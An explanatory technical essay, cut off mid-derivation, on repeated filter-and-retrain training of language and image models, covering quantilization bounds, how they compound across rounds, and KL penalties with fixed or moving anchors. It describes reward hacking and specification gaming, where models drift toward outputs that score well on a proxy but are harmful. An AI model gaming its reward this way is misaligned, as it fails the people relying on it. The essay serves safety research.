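# Keeping repeated filter-and-retrain loops mild: KL penalties, data mixing, round limits and early stopping

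## The filter-and-retrain loop and the bound from a single selection step

Filter-and-retrain methods improve a language model with its own outputs. The model writes many answers to a set of prompts, a scoring rule ranks them, and developers fine-tune the model on the best-scoring ones. They can then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Developers use these methods mostly to reduce cost, since expert-written training data are scarce and a model can write thousands of answers. The weak point is the score, called a proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. The match is imperfect, so selecting on the score also favours undesirable outputs that happen to score well.

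One cycle can do only limited damage of this kind, because if developers keep the best tenth of the samples, no output can become more than ten times as likely as before. Repeating the cycle removes that limit, and the model drifts toward pure maximization of the score. Four common safeguards are a penalty for departing from the original model, some base-model or human data in every round's training mix, a cap on the number of rounds, and early stopping when held-out metrics turn down. The question is whether any of them restores a limit comparable to that of a single cycle.

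### One round of the loop

A language model writes an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) starts from this product. For a fixed prompt, a model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete outputs. In what follows, p₀ is the base model, the one developers start from, p₀(x) is the probability that it produces output x, and p_t is the model after round t.

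*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple form of the cycle. For each prompt in a batch, the current model writes K responses. A reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict human preferences, scores them, and the developers keep only the highest-scoring one. They fine-tune the current model on the kept responses, sample from the fine-tuned model in the next round, and repeat until the reward stops rising. Dong and colleagues call 1/K the acceptance ratio; the more general name is the kept fraction, q. Other filters keep the top few responses from a larger pool, or every response above a fixed score, but the steps come in the same order.

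The reward model in their chat experiment is an example of a loose proxy. It picked the response people preferred in 75.48 percent of validation comparisons, compared with 68 percent for an existing model, GPT-J-6B. It was still wrong about one time in four, and its errors may affect the top-ranked responses, which are the ones the filter keeps.

Fine-tuning here is ordinary supervised learning, in which the optimizer adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of the kept outputs. This objective is highest when the model's distribution equals the distribution of its training data. Exact fit is the assumption that training reaches this point. Real training only approximates it, but the assumption makes a round easy to compute, because p₁ is then the distribution of the outputs that passed the filter.

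### The published versions

Zelikman and colleagues' *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) applies the loop to reasoning by keeping the step-by-step rationales that end in the right answer and fine-tuning on them. When the model gets a problem wrong, STaR gives it the answer as a hint and has it write a rationale that leads there. RAFT uses best-of-K selection against a preference model, for both chat models and image generators. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues' *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) generates a dataset from the model, then fine-tunes on it offline in several passes, raising the score threshold each time. Singh and colleagues simplified this into ReST-EM, which replaces the graded score with a pass/fail check, and tested it on competition mathematics and coding. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues' *BOND* (2024) trains a model to imitate the best of N samples,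 so that it needs only one sample at run time. They applied the method to summarization and to Google's Gemma models.

ReST-EM restarts every round's fine-tuning from the base model's weights, while ReST continues from the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues found that restarting gave comparable results on the training task and much better transfer to other tasks. If the model fit each round's data exactly, the starting weights would make no difference, so their finding is a small piece of evidence about how far real training is from an exact fit.

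In recent work these methods appear mostly as baselines and as parts of larger pipelines. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and describes it as an accuracy-first method that often makes calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy) much worse. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) adapts STaR's sampling and filtering to bootstrap training data for longer reasoning strategies. *ReST-RL* (2025), a method for coding models, uses the reward filter to select partial solutions from which reinforcement learning starts afresh, and no longer trains the model to imitate the filtered text directly.

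### Quantilization and its bound

The limit on a single round comes from work that predates all of these systems. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed quantilization as an alternative to maximizing an objective that leaves out some of what people care about. A q-quantilizer starts with a base distribution over possible actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples one from the top q fraction in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base distribution can produce.

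Developers who sample from p₀, keep the top tenth by reward and achieve exact fit have therefore built a 0.1-quantilizer of p₀. The key property is a cap on the density ratio, p₁(x)/p₀(x), which is how many times likelier an output is under the trained model than under the base model:

p₁(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q, for every output x.

The bound follows from counting copies. Suppose the developers draw n outputs from p₀ and keep m of them, so that q = m/n. On average, n·p₀(x) of the draws are copies of x. The kept set cannot contain more copies of x than the draw did, so it contains at most n·p₀(x) on average. Dividing by m shows that the average share of x in the kept set is at most p₀(x)·n/m, which is p₀(x)/q. This holds however the outputs are scored. It applies to best-of-K with m = 1 and n = K, and for that case Sessa and colleagues derive the exact distribution, which is the base probability times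 a factor of at most 1 and a factor of at most K.

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Write E₀ and E₁ for averages under p₀ and p₁. Then

E₁[c] = Σ p₁(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q)·Σ p₀(x)·c(x) = E₀[c]/q.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, illustrates this single-step bound with two examples. The expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

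The bound is unusual because its proof assumes only that the cost c is non-negative, so it holds without anyone measuring the cost or guessing what it is. The same factor of 1/q applies to the rates of insecure code, subtly false medical advice, and failures nobody has thought to name. By contrast, a safety classifier or test suite covers only the failures its designers had in mind.

Taylor also proved that no policy gains more reward than the q-quantilizer for the same worst-case guarantee. Suppose designers know only the cost's average under the base model and want to guarantee that the trained model's expected cost is at most 1/q times that average. The guarantee must hold for every cost function, including one that puts the entire cost on a single output x. For that function, training multiplies the expected cost by p(x)/p₀(x), so the guarantee requires p(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q for every x. The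 policy that gains the most reward under this cap raises the highest-scoring outputs to their caps until the probabilities sum to 1. These outputs are the top q fraction under the base model, so this policy is the q-quantilizer.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem and adds that a policy's worst case is unbounded if it gives any probability to an action the base distribution never takes, because the entire hidden cost could come from that action.

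### Conditions on the bound

Someone has to control the kept fraction, but a pass/fail filter doesn't let anyone set it directly. When ReST-EM or STaR keeps only correct solutions, the kept fraction on each problem is the model's own success rate. If the model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, any solution that reaches the right answer becomes 50 times likelier in one round, even if its reasoning is wrong. *STaR* reports that such solutions are common where guessing works well, as with yes/no questions, and leaves filtering out bad reasoning in those settings as an open problem.

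The cap does not apply to rationales that STaR generates with hints. The counting argument requires the training data to be a subset of draws from p₀, but the model writes these rationales after seeing the answer, so they come from a different distribution. Without the hint, p₀ may give them almost no probability. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that hinting substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

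The bound also depends on the base model, because it multiplies the base model's failure rate. With a factor of ten, a rate of 1 in a million stays small after one round, but a rate of 1 in 20 can reach 1 in 2. The bound also holds for each prompt separately. If p₀ gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in five, a factor of ten sets no limit on that prompt. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* sets a strict requirement that one should be able to sample from the base distribution many times and never get a bad output. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. The essay suggests training a generative model on what humans do, which roughly describes a pretrained language model, including all the bad behaviour that human text contains.

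The restriction to non-negative costs matters because the bound doesn't account for lost benefits. Suppose that 1 percent of base outputs carry a hidden harm of 1,000 units, another 1 percent carry a hidden benefit of 1,000, and the proxy happens to rank the harmful outputs near the top and the beneficial ones near the bottom. The average hidden effect starts at zero. After one round at q = 0.1, the beneficial outputs are gone, the harmful ones make up 10 percent of the total, and the average hidden effect is −100. Gross harm grew tenfold, as the bound allows, but the net effect started at zero, so no multiple of it can limit the net loss. Carey proves the general version. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad they can be, either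 imitation or outright optimization has a better guarantee than anything in between. The bound is therefore most useful to designers who worry about rare disasters and can accept losing rare large benefits.

The cap also applies to only one selection at a time. Selecting two responses independently, each at q = 0.1, can make a particular pair 100 times likelier than under the base model, while selecting whole pairs at the same q would cap the increase at 10 times. The probability of a harm that needs several outputs together can therefore grow by much more than a factor of 1/q. MIRI notes in the same announcement that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an agent that takes hundreds of separately selected steps is in that situation.

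Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. One was a simulated hopping robot whose proxy reward was how far it leaned forward, and another was a pinball game in which the player could gain points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalized. Reinforcement learning on the proxy gamed the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers got better true scores than the optimizers. Only the hopper quantilizer at q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments were small, with between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task, and the quantilizers were networks trained on a filtered sample, so the formal guarantee did not strictly apply to them. The results still fit the theory, which limits losses but does not guarantee gains in true performance.

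### Density ratio and KL divergence

Work on reinforcement learning for language models usually measures drift by KL divergence instead of by the largest density ratio. The KL divergence of p from p₀ is

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/p₀(x)),

the average log density ratio over the outputs that the trained model itself produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so a cap on the density ratio caps KL as well: if no output is more than 10 times likelier than before, KL is at most log 10, or 2.30 nats. A quantilizer reaches this ceiling exactly, because every output it keeps has the same ratio, 1/q.

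The implication does not run the other way. Take a base model with three possible outputs, the third of them very rare, and two trained models:

| | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 50% | 100% | 45.72% |
| Output 2 | 49.999% | 0% | 45.72% |
| Output 3 | 0.001% | 0% | 8.56% |
| KL from base | – | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Largest density ratio | – | 2 | 8,560 |

Models A and B have the same KL divergence from the base model, about 0.7 nats. Model A drops half of what the base model did and doubles the probability of the rest. Model B makes the two common outputs slightly less likely and the rare third output 8,560 times likelier. The third output's log ratio in model B is about 9 nats, but its weight is only 0.0856, so it adds 0.78 to the KL sum, and the two common outputs subtract 0.08. If the third output is the harmful one, model A never produces it and model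 B produces it about once in twelve answers.

Dong and colleagues chose this direction of KL for RAFT's optional penalty, arguing that a small value keeps the model away from responses that the initial model would rarely give. This is true of responses with zero base probability, since KL becomes infinite if the trained model gives them any probability. The protection is weak for responses that are merely rare, as model B shows, because KL grows only logarithmically as their base probability shrinks.

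### A worked example

One numerical example is enough to compare the safeguards. Each output has a reward rank between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the base model's outputs that score below it. The base model's outputs are therefore spread uniformly over the ranks, with a mean of 0.50. The filter keeps a fraction q = 0.1 of the outputs, and training reproduces the distribution of the kept outputs exactly. The harmful outputs are those with ranks above 0.99999, so the base model produces one of them once in 100,000 answers.

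After one round, p₁ is uniform over the ranks from 0.9 to 1, and the mean rank is 0.95. The harmful set lies entirely inside the kept tenth, so its probability becomes 0.00001/0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is the most the bound allows. A million answers would then include about 100 harmful ones, compared with 10 from the base model.

Placing the harmful outputs at the top of the ranking is deliberately pessimistic. If they were spread evenly over the ranks, their rate would stay at 1 in 100,000, and if they all scored below 0.9, the filter would remove them. But the pessimistic case is realistic, since a proxy may be least reliable at its highest scores, and it is the case in which filtering raises the harmful rate the most.

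Best-of-10 selection has the same cap but does slightly worse on reward, as Taylor's theorem implies. It raises the mean rank to 10/11, about 0.91, and the harmful probability to just under 1 in 10,000. It also stays closer to the base model on average, at 1.40 nats against the quantilizer's 2.30. With either method, the second round samples from p₁ instead of p₀, so the factor of ten applies to a rate that has already grown tenfold.

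## What happens to the bound when rounds repeat

The single-step bound still holds in round 2, but it compares p₂ with p₁, the model that wrote the samples, and p₁ has already moved away from the base model. The two caps multiply. If p₂(x) is at most p₁(x)/q, and p₁(x) is at most p₀(x)/q, then p₂(x) can be as large as p₀(x)/q². After k rounds the general guarantee is

p_k(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q^k, for every output x,

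and the expected value of any non-negative cost can grow by the same factor. At q = 0.1 the factor is 10 after one round and 10,000 after four.

In repeated quantilization, the worst case in each round falls on the same outputs, so combining the worst cases does not make the bound too pessimistic, as it can when they fall on different outputs. Under exact fit, p₁ produces only the top q of the base model's outputs, in their original proportions. Ranking those outputs by the same reward and keeping the top q of them leaves the top q² of the base model's outputs, again in their original proportions. So k rounds at kept fraction q are the same as one selection of the top q^k, and the surviving outputs reach the cap exactly. If the fractions differ between rounds, they multiply, so keeping 20 percent and then 5 percent is the same as keeping the top 1 percent.

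Taylor's optimality result also holds for repeated rounds. Since p_k is a quantilizer of the base model at q^k, no other policy gets more proxy reward under a cap of 1/q^k. But at q = 0.1, that cap, and with it the risk allowed, grows tenfold with every round.

### Five rounds of the worked example

Under exact fit, five rounds at q = 0.1, with the harmful set again in the top 0.00001 of the ranking, go as follows.

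| Round | Ranks the model still produces | Mean rank | Harmful outputs | Largest density ratio | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.995 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 0.999 to 1 | 0.9995 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 0.9999 to 1 | 0.99995 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9.21 |
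| 5 | 0.99999 to 1 | 0.999995 | all | 100,000 | 11.51 |

In round 5 the kept tenth is exactly the harmful set, so the retrained model produces only harmful outputs. Most of the improvement in rank comes early. From round 2 to round 5 the mean rank rises by less than 0.005, while the harmful share of outputs rises from 1 in 1,000 to all of them. The raw score may still rise noticeably over those rounds if a few outputs score far above the rest, so a reward curve can look normal throughout.

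An equally rare harmful set slightly lower in the ranking, just above rank 0.995, grows to 1 in 10,000 after round 1 and 1 in 1,000 after round 2, and round 3 removes it completely. More rounds can therefore remove harms that score fairly well while increasing the share of those at the very top.

The table also assumes very large samples. A developer who draws 1,000 outputs in round 1 has only a 1 percent chance of drawing a harmful one. If the model then reproduced exactly the 100 outputs that passed the filter, harmful outputs would disappear permanently in 99 of 100 training runs. In the remaining run, the harmful output would make up 1 percent of the kept data, then about 10 percent after round 2, and nearly everything after round 3. The average over runs is still about 1 in 100 after three rounds, as in the table, but a developer who inspects one run will probably see nothing wrong.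 Real models generalize from the kept outputs to similar ones, so harmful outputs would neither disappear nor take over this completely.

### Best-of-K rounds and pass/fail filters

Best-of-K selection compounds in the same way. The derivation in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the best of n draws has rank u or lower only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. After one round of best-of-K, the model therefore produces an output of rank u or lower with probability u^K. In round 2, all K draws must again rank that low, so the probability becomes (u^K)^K, or u^(K²). After k rounds the model matches best-of-K^k from the base model, so four rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-256. Sessa and colleagues build the iterative version of BOND on this identity.

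In the worked example, best-of-10 lags the quantilizer by about one round. Its outputs are 9.5 percent harmful after four rounds, 63 percent after five and more than 99.9 percent after six.

Adding up the KL divergence of each round would underestimate how far the model has drifted from the base model. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, and close to that value when each individual output is rare, as with long texts. Each round of best-of-4 therefore moves the model about 0.64 nats from its predecessor, which sums to 2.55 nats over four rounds. But four rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-256, which is about 4.55 nats from the base model.

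If the filter's standard is fixed and the model fits the filtered data exactly, the bound stops growing after round 1. Suppose the filter keeps every correct solution, as in STaR and ReST-EM. With exact fit, p₁ is the base model restricted to correct solutions, so in round 2 the kept fraction is 1 and training no longer changes the model. The total density ratio stays at its round 1 value, one over the base model's success rate on that problem. In practice, later rounds keep improving the model, because real training falls short of an exact fit and each round closes part of the gap. ReST raises its score threshold over time, so its bound multiplies across rounds again.

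Exact fit also predicts that all correct solutions keep their relative frequencies. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that under reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards, the model instead converges on a few correct solutions per problem and neglects others. Its Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, falls as training goes on. Reinforcement learning differs from filtering, but the result suggests that the idealized calculation can overestimate variety even where it shows no multiplication across rounds.

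### Where the loop ends up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out the long-run behaviour. Their motivating example is a loop that arises by accident. Image generators such as Midjourney show a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that train later models. They assume that, given K samples from the current model, the user picks x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r is the reward. A picture that scores one point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. Training on the picks multiplies p_t(x) by a factor that is always below K, so the cap of K per round applies here too.

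Their Lemma 2.2 gives the speed of improvement. Write E_t and Var_t for the average and variance under p_t, and r* for the highest reward the base model can reach. Then

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K−1)/K) · Var_t[e^r]/e^(r*).

The gain comes from differences between candidates. If a₁ to a_K are the candidates' values of e^r, the expected value of the pick exceeds their average by the sum of (a_i − a_j)² over all pairs, divided by K times the sum of the a's. The gain is zero when all the values are equal. Averaging over draws turns the squared differences into a multiple of the variance.

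Convergence follows from this inequality. The share of outputs that score close to r* never falls from one round to the next, so while the average is well short of the maximum, some variance remains and each round raises the average by at least a fixed amount. The average cannot pass the maximum, so the shortfall must shrink to zero, and the variance with it. The lemma assumes exact fit, the same reward function in every round, and a reward with an upper limit that the base model can come arbitrarily close to. Retraining the reward model between rounds breaks the second assumption, but the p₀(x)/q^k cap still applies because it holds for any scoring.

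Under the added assumption that the base model gives positive probability to outputs with the highest reward, Theorem 2.1 shows that the loop converges to the base model restricted to those outputs. They keep their original proportions because outputs with equal reward get the same multiplier in every round. In the limit, the density ratio is one over the base probability of the top-scoring set. The ratio is therefore always capped, but the developers no longer choose the cap, and it gets weaker the rarer the top-scoring outputs are. With a finely graded reward and no ties, the top-scoring set for each prompt is a single answer.

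*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reaches a matching conclusion for filters that always take the best of n, with n at least 2 and a base model that gives every output some probability. It shows that the limit is a Nash equilibrium of a game where two policies compete to produce the higher-scoring output, so neither gains by changing strategy. When nothing ties the policies to the original model, no other policy beats the limiting one more than half the time as judged by the reward, so the limiting policy produces only top-scoring outputs.

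Ferbach and colleagues also compare the loop with KL-regularized training, which maximizes E[r] − β·KL(p‖p₀), where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its starting point. The solution is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β). Their Lemma 2.1 shows that when K is very large, one round of soft choice multiplies p_t(x) by e^(r(x)) and rescales. After t rounds the model is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x)), which is the KL-regularized solution for β = 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds to β = 0.01. This result assumes exact fit and a finite average of e^r.

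The soft choice matters here, because always taking the best of unlimited samples would reach the maximum in one round. For hard best-of-N selection, Sessa and colleagues find that one round solves a KL-regularized problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the output's rank and β is 1/(N−1). Since N multiplies across rounds, four rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-256, which lowers β from 1/3 to 1/255. The equivalent penalty therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds under hard selection, whereas under soft choice it shrinks in inverse proportion to that number.

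### Experiments on repeated filtering

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They pretrained an image generator on the 50,000 training images, then ran ten rounds of retraining without real data. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500, one in twenty, by soft choice. The reward was a separate classifier's probability that the image shows an aeroplane, multiplied by 5. Average reward rose in every round, and the model collapsed to producing planes.

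By a rough calculation, if the classifier were always certain and right and the model fit the selected samples exactly, one round of choosing from 20 samples would take planes from 10 percent of the output to about 82 percent, and a second round would take them to over 99 percent. The actual run was much slower, with the share of planes peaking only near the end, but it reached the same result.

A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it picked, a reward that does not explicitly favour any class. The class proportions still drifted apart round after round, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar curves. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, went up, so image quality did not obviously suffer. The damage was mostly to the mix of classes, which a check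 that rates one image at a time would miss. On simple two-dimensional data, even very mild selection, keeping one sample out of two for five rounds, collapsed the model onto a single cluster. Runs that put real data back into each round stayed stable.

*SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of large image generators. In the procedure it analyses, developers keep every sample and weight it by its reward. After k rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to r(x)^k·p₀(x), so the relative likelihood of any two outputs x and y changes by a factor of (r(x)/r(y))^k. Over fifty rounds, an output with a reward of 1.0 gains a factor of 194 over an output with a reward of 0.9, even though weighting looks much gentler than discarding nine samples in ten.

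Liao and colleagues tested something close to a filter on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model with 2.5 billion parameters. They gave zero weight to samples with below-average rewards and weighted the rest by how far they exceeded the average. Training collapsed both with and without a penalty on drift. The penalty measured drift from a running average of recent models, so the result doesn't show what a penalty tied to the original model would do. They also attribute the collapse partly to the lack of any signal that pushes the model away from bad samples, and their evidence does not separate this cause from concentration.

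Their own method uses negative weights for below-average samples and limits drift per round. It ran for 2,000 rounds on a 64-billion-parameter image generator and was still improving, while two rival methods had levelled off. After 500 rounds of training on three rewards together, four reward models not used in training also gave its images higher scores. Many rounds therefore do not always lead to visible collapse. But these four models are also learned models of image quality and may miss the same flaws as the training rewards, and a higher average score is little evidence about rare outputs.

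Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty shows the gap between proxy and purpose more directly. *GARDO* (2025) trained image generators this way with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The result was reward hacking, with a high proxy reward but poor results on metrics the model had not trained on, including two measures of image quality and one of diversity. Like filter-and-retrain, GRPO repeatedly samples from the current model and rewards the best outputs, though it doesn't use a hard filter.

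### The same loop as a search algorithm

Filter-and-retrain is the cross-entropy method with a language model as the probability distribution. Engineers have long used this method for optimization. They keep a distribution over candidate solutions, draw a sample, score it, refit the distribution to a top percentage of the sample, and repeat. The method is meant to converge on the highest-scoring solutions, which is the behavior that worries users of filter-and-retrain.

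*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when repeated evaluations of the same solution give different scores, refitting to a top percentage of samples optimizes a quantile, roughly how good a solution looks on its lucky draws, rather than the expected score. Suppose half the samples use strategy A, which always scores 6, and half use strategy B, which scores 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The top 10 percent of samples are then exactly B's lucky ones, so after one round the model uses only B and the average score has dropped from 4 to 2. The paper also proposes a variant that optimizes the expected score.

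Filter-and-retrain has the same problem when scores depend partly on chance, as in an agent task where the outcome varies between attempts. Noise also means that k rounds are no longer equivalent to one selection of the top q^k, because chance affects an output's score separately in each round. The cap of p₀(x)/q^k still holds, but only as an upper limit.

### Why developers repeat rounds anyway

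Repeating rounds greatly reduces sampling. Selecting the top 1 percent in one step takes about 100 draws for each example kept. Two rounds of 10 percent take 10 draws per kept example from the base model and, after fine-tuning, 10 more from p₁, for a total of 20 if both rounds keep the same number. Round 2 needs so few because p₁'s outputs already lie in the top tenth. In general, k rounds take k/q draws per kept example, while one step to the same distribution takes 1/q^k. For the four rounds in the table, that is 40 draws instead of 10,000.

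Spreading selection over many gentle rounds requires the least sampling. If developers keep roughly 37 percent of outputs in each of nine rounds, a 10,000-fold selection needs only about 25 draws per kept example. Each round also requires a training run, but Sessa and colleagues still suggest going as low as best-of-2 in each step, because a large N requires too many samples and makes the method more sensitive to errors in estimating an output's rank. They also report that small steps make training more stable and remove the need to fix a large N in advance. However, they warn that too large an N over-optimizes the reward, and by their own identity M rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to best-of-N^M. Developers who use a small N therefore still have to decide when to stop.

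Developers also repeat rounds because one round can improve a model only so much. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that distilling best-of-N once makes the model only as good as best-of-N from the original, so improving it further by this route means distilling again. Yang and colleagues say the iterative version of BOND takes too much computation to be practical, and they try to reach nearly the same limit faster.

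None of these savings makes the final distribution milder. Under exact fit, four rounds at 40 draws in total and one step at 10,000 draws produce the same model, with the same 1 in 10 harmful outputs. If anything, the large number of draws that one-step selection needs is an accidental safeguard. A developer who uses 100 draws per kept example in one step cannot make any output more than 100 times likelier than before. Splitting the same 100 draws into ten rounds of best-of-10 raises that cap to 10 billion times.

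## KL penalties toward the original model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward to discourage drift from the original model. The same penalty could also help keep a filter-and-retrain loop mild, but its effect over repeated rounds depends on where developers apply it and which model they measure drift from. They can apply it in the reward objective, where it offsets the score, or in the fine-tuning loss, where it limits how closely the model imitates the kept samples. They can measure drift from the base model in every round (a fixed anchor) or from the previous round's model (a moving anchor).

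### A penalty in the reward objective

With a fixed anchor, training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

E_p[r] − β·KL(p‖p₀),

where r is the reward and β is the price of one nat of drift, in units of reward. To solve it, write the objective as a sum over outputs, add a multiplier λ for the condition that probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero:

r(x) − β·(log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

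The log density ratio is therefore r(x)/β plus a constant, which gives

p(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, with Z = E₀[exp(r/β)].

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the base policy by the reward.

The solution depends on the base model, the reward and β. The current model does not appear in it, so solving the problem again from p₁ gives p₁ back, and the hundredth round leaves the model where the first one put it. The size of the departure also has a limit if the reward does. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. Z is an average of exp(r/β), so it is at least the value at the lowest reward, and hence

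p(x)/p₀(x) ≤ exp(Δ/β), for every output x.

When Δ = 1, setting β = 1/log 10, or about 0.43, caps the ratio at 10. One top-10-percent selection gives the same cap, but with the KL penalty it holds after any number of rounds.

Rejection sampling leads to the same cap. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates a standard result: if developers accept each base-model output with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward, the accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. No output has an acceptance probability below exp(−Δ/β). At β = 0.43 that minimum is about one in ten, so the counting argument for a single selection step gives a cap of 10.

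Soft acceptance also preserves outputs that a hard filter discards. The ratio of new to base probability differs by a factor of exp(Δ/β) between the best-scoring and worst-scoring outputs, so at β = 0.43 no output falls below a tenth of its base probability. A hidden benefit that the proxy scores badly can therefore shrink to a tenth of its base level, whereas a quantilizer can remove it entirely.

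The drawback is a much weaker push toward high reward. If the reward in the worked example is the output's rank, β = 0.43 raises the mean rank only from 0.50 to 0.68, compared with 0.95 for one round of quantilization, and makes the top outputs only 2.6 times as likely. This is well below the guaranteed cap of 10 because the cap must hold for every possible distribution of rewards, and evenly spread ranks are far from the worst case. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the mean rank to 0.90 and the top ratio to 10, but the general cap at that setting is exp(10), about 22,000. If the reward is instead 1 on the harmful set and 0 everywhere else, β = 0.1 raises the harmful share from 1 in 100,000 to 18 percent.

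Developers can close this gap by replacing each raw score with the output's rank among base-model outputs for the same prompt, then tilting on the ranks. Apart from ties, the ranks are evenly spread whatever the distribution of raw scores, so the largest ratio is (1/β)/(1 − exp(−1/β)), which is 10.000 at β = 0.1. The ranks have to come from base-model samples in every round, because ranking against the current model's outputs would change the reference point.

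Best-of-n selection comes very close to this rank tilt. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n gives essentially the best trade-off between KL and win rate, the chance of outscoring a base-model output. In the worked example, where the win rate is the mean rank, best-of-10 reaches 0.91 at a KL of 1.403 nats, and the exact rank tilt reaches the same win rate at 1.398. By Taylor's theorem, the quantilizer is better when the constraint is on the largest density ratio, so the choice of filter depends on whether designers want to limit the average departure from the original model or the worst one.

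### When the anchor moves

If each round measures the penalty from the previous round's model, p_t takes the place of p₀ in the solution, and each round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After t rounds

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(t·r(x)/β),

which is the fixed-anchor solution for a penalty of β/t. The cap becomes exp(tΔ/β), or 10^t at the setting that gave 10 before.

The reward's distribution determines how close the loop comes to that cap. With rank as the reward, four rounds at β = 0.43 raise the largest ratio to 9.2, far below the cap of 10,000. With a reward of 1 on the harmful set and 0 elsewhere, the harmful share is about 9 percent after four rounds and half after five.

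*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior over outputs, the reward as evidence about which outputs are good, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. On this view, a fixed anchor applies the evidence once, while a moving anchor uses the posterior as the new prior and counts the same evidence again. The model then becomes more and more certain without any new evidence.

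Plain filter-and-retrain implicitly applies a KL penalty toward the model that generated the samples. Anil and colleagues prove that the distribution of outputs passing a filter solves a KL-regularized problem in which r/β, the reward divided by the penalty weight, is the logarithm of each output's chance of acceptance. If developers always sample from the base model, the penalty stays anchored to it and further rounds add nothing. If they sample from the latest model, the anchor moves and the bound multiplies with each round.

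A developer running such a loop might try to fix the anchor by subtracting β·log(p_t(x)/p₀(x)) from each sample's reward before ranking. With a top-q filter and exact fit, every surviving output has the same density ratio after round 1, so the subtraction lowers every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. The loop still produces an entirely harmful model after its five rounds, just as it would without the penalty. With best-of-10, however, higher-ranked outputs have higher ratios after round 1. If the reward is the rank and β = 0.43, the penalty outweighs the reward at every rank, so round 2 selects the worst of the ten candidates.

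A soft filter can correct for past drift if developers accept each sample from p_t with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β)·p₀(x)/p_t(x). Dividing by p_t cancels the model's current preferences, so the accepted outputs follow the fixed-anchor solution in every round. This is feasible for language models because developers can compute an output's probability under both models. The correction fails only for outputs that p_t can no longer produce or produces too rarely to appear among the samples.

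### A penalty in the fine-tuning loss

The simplest change to an existing loop is to leave the filter alone and add a term to the fine-tuning loss. Let f be the distribution of the kept samples. Training then minimizes

−Σ f(x)·log p(x) + κ·KL(p‖p₀),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, again with a multiplier for the probabilities, gives

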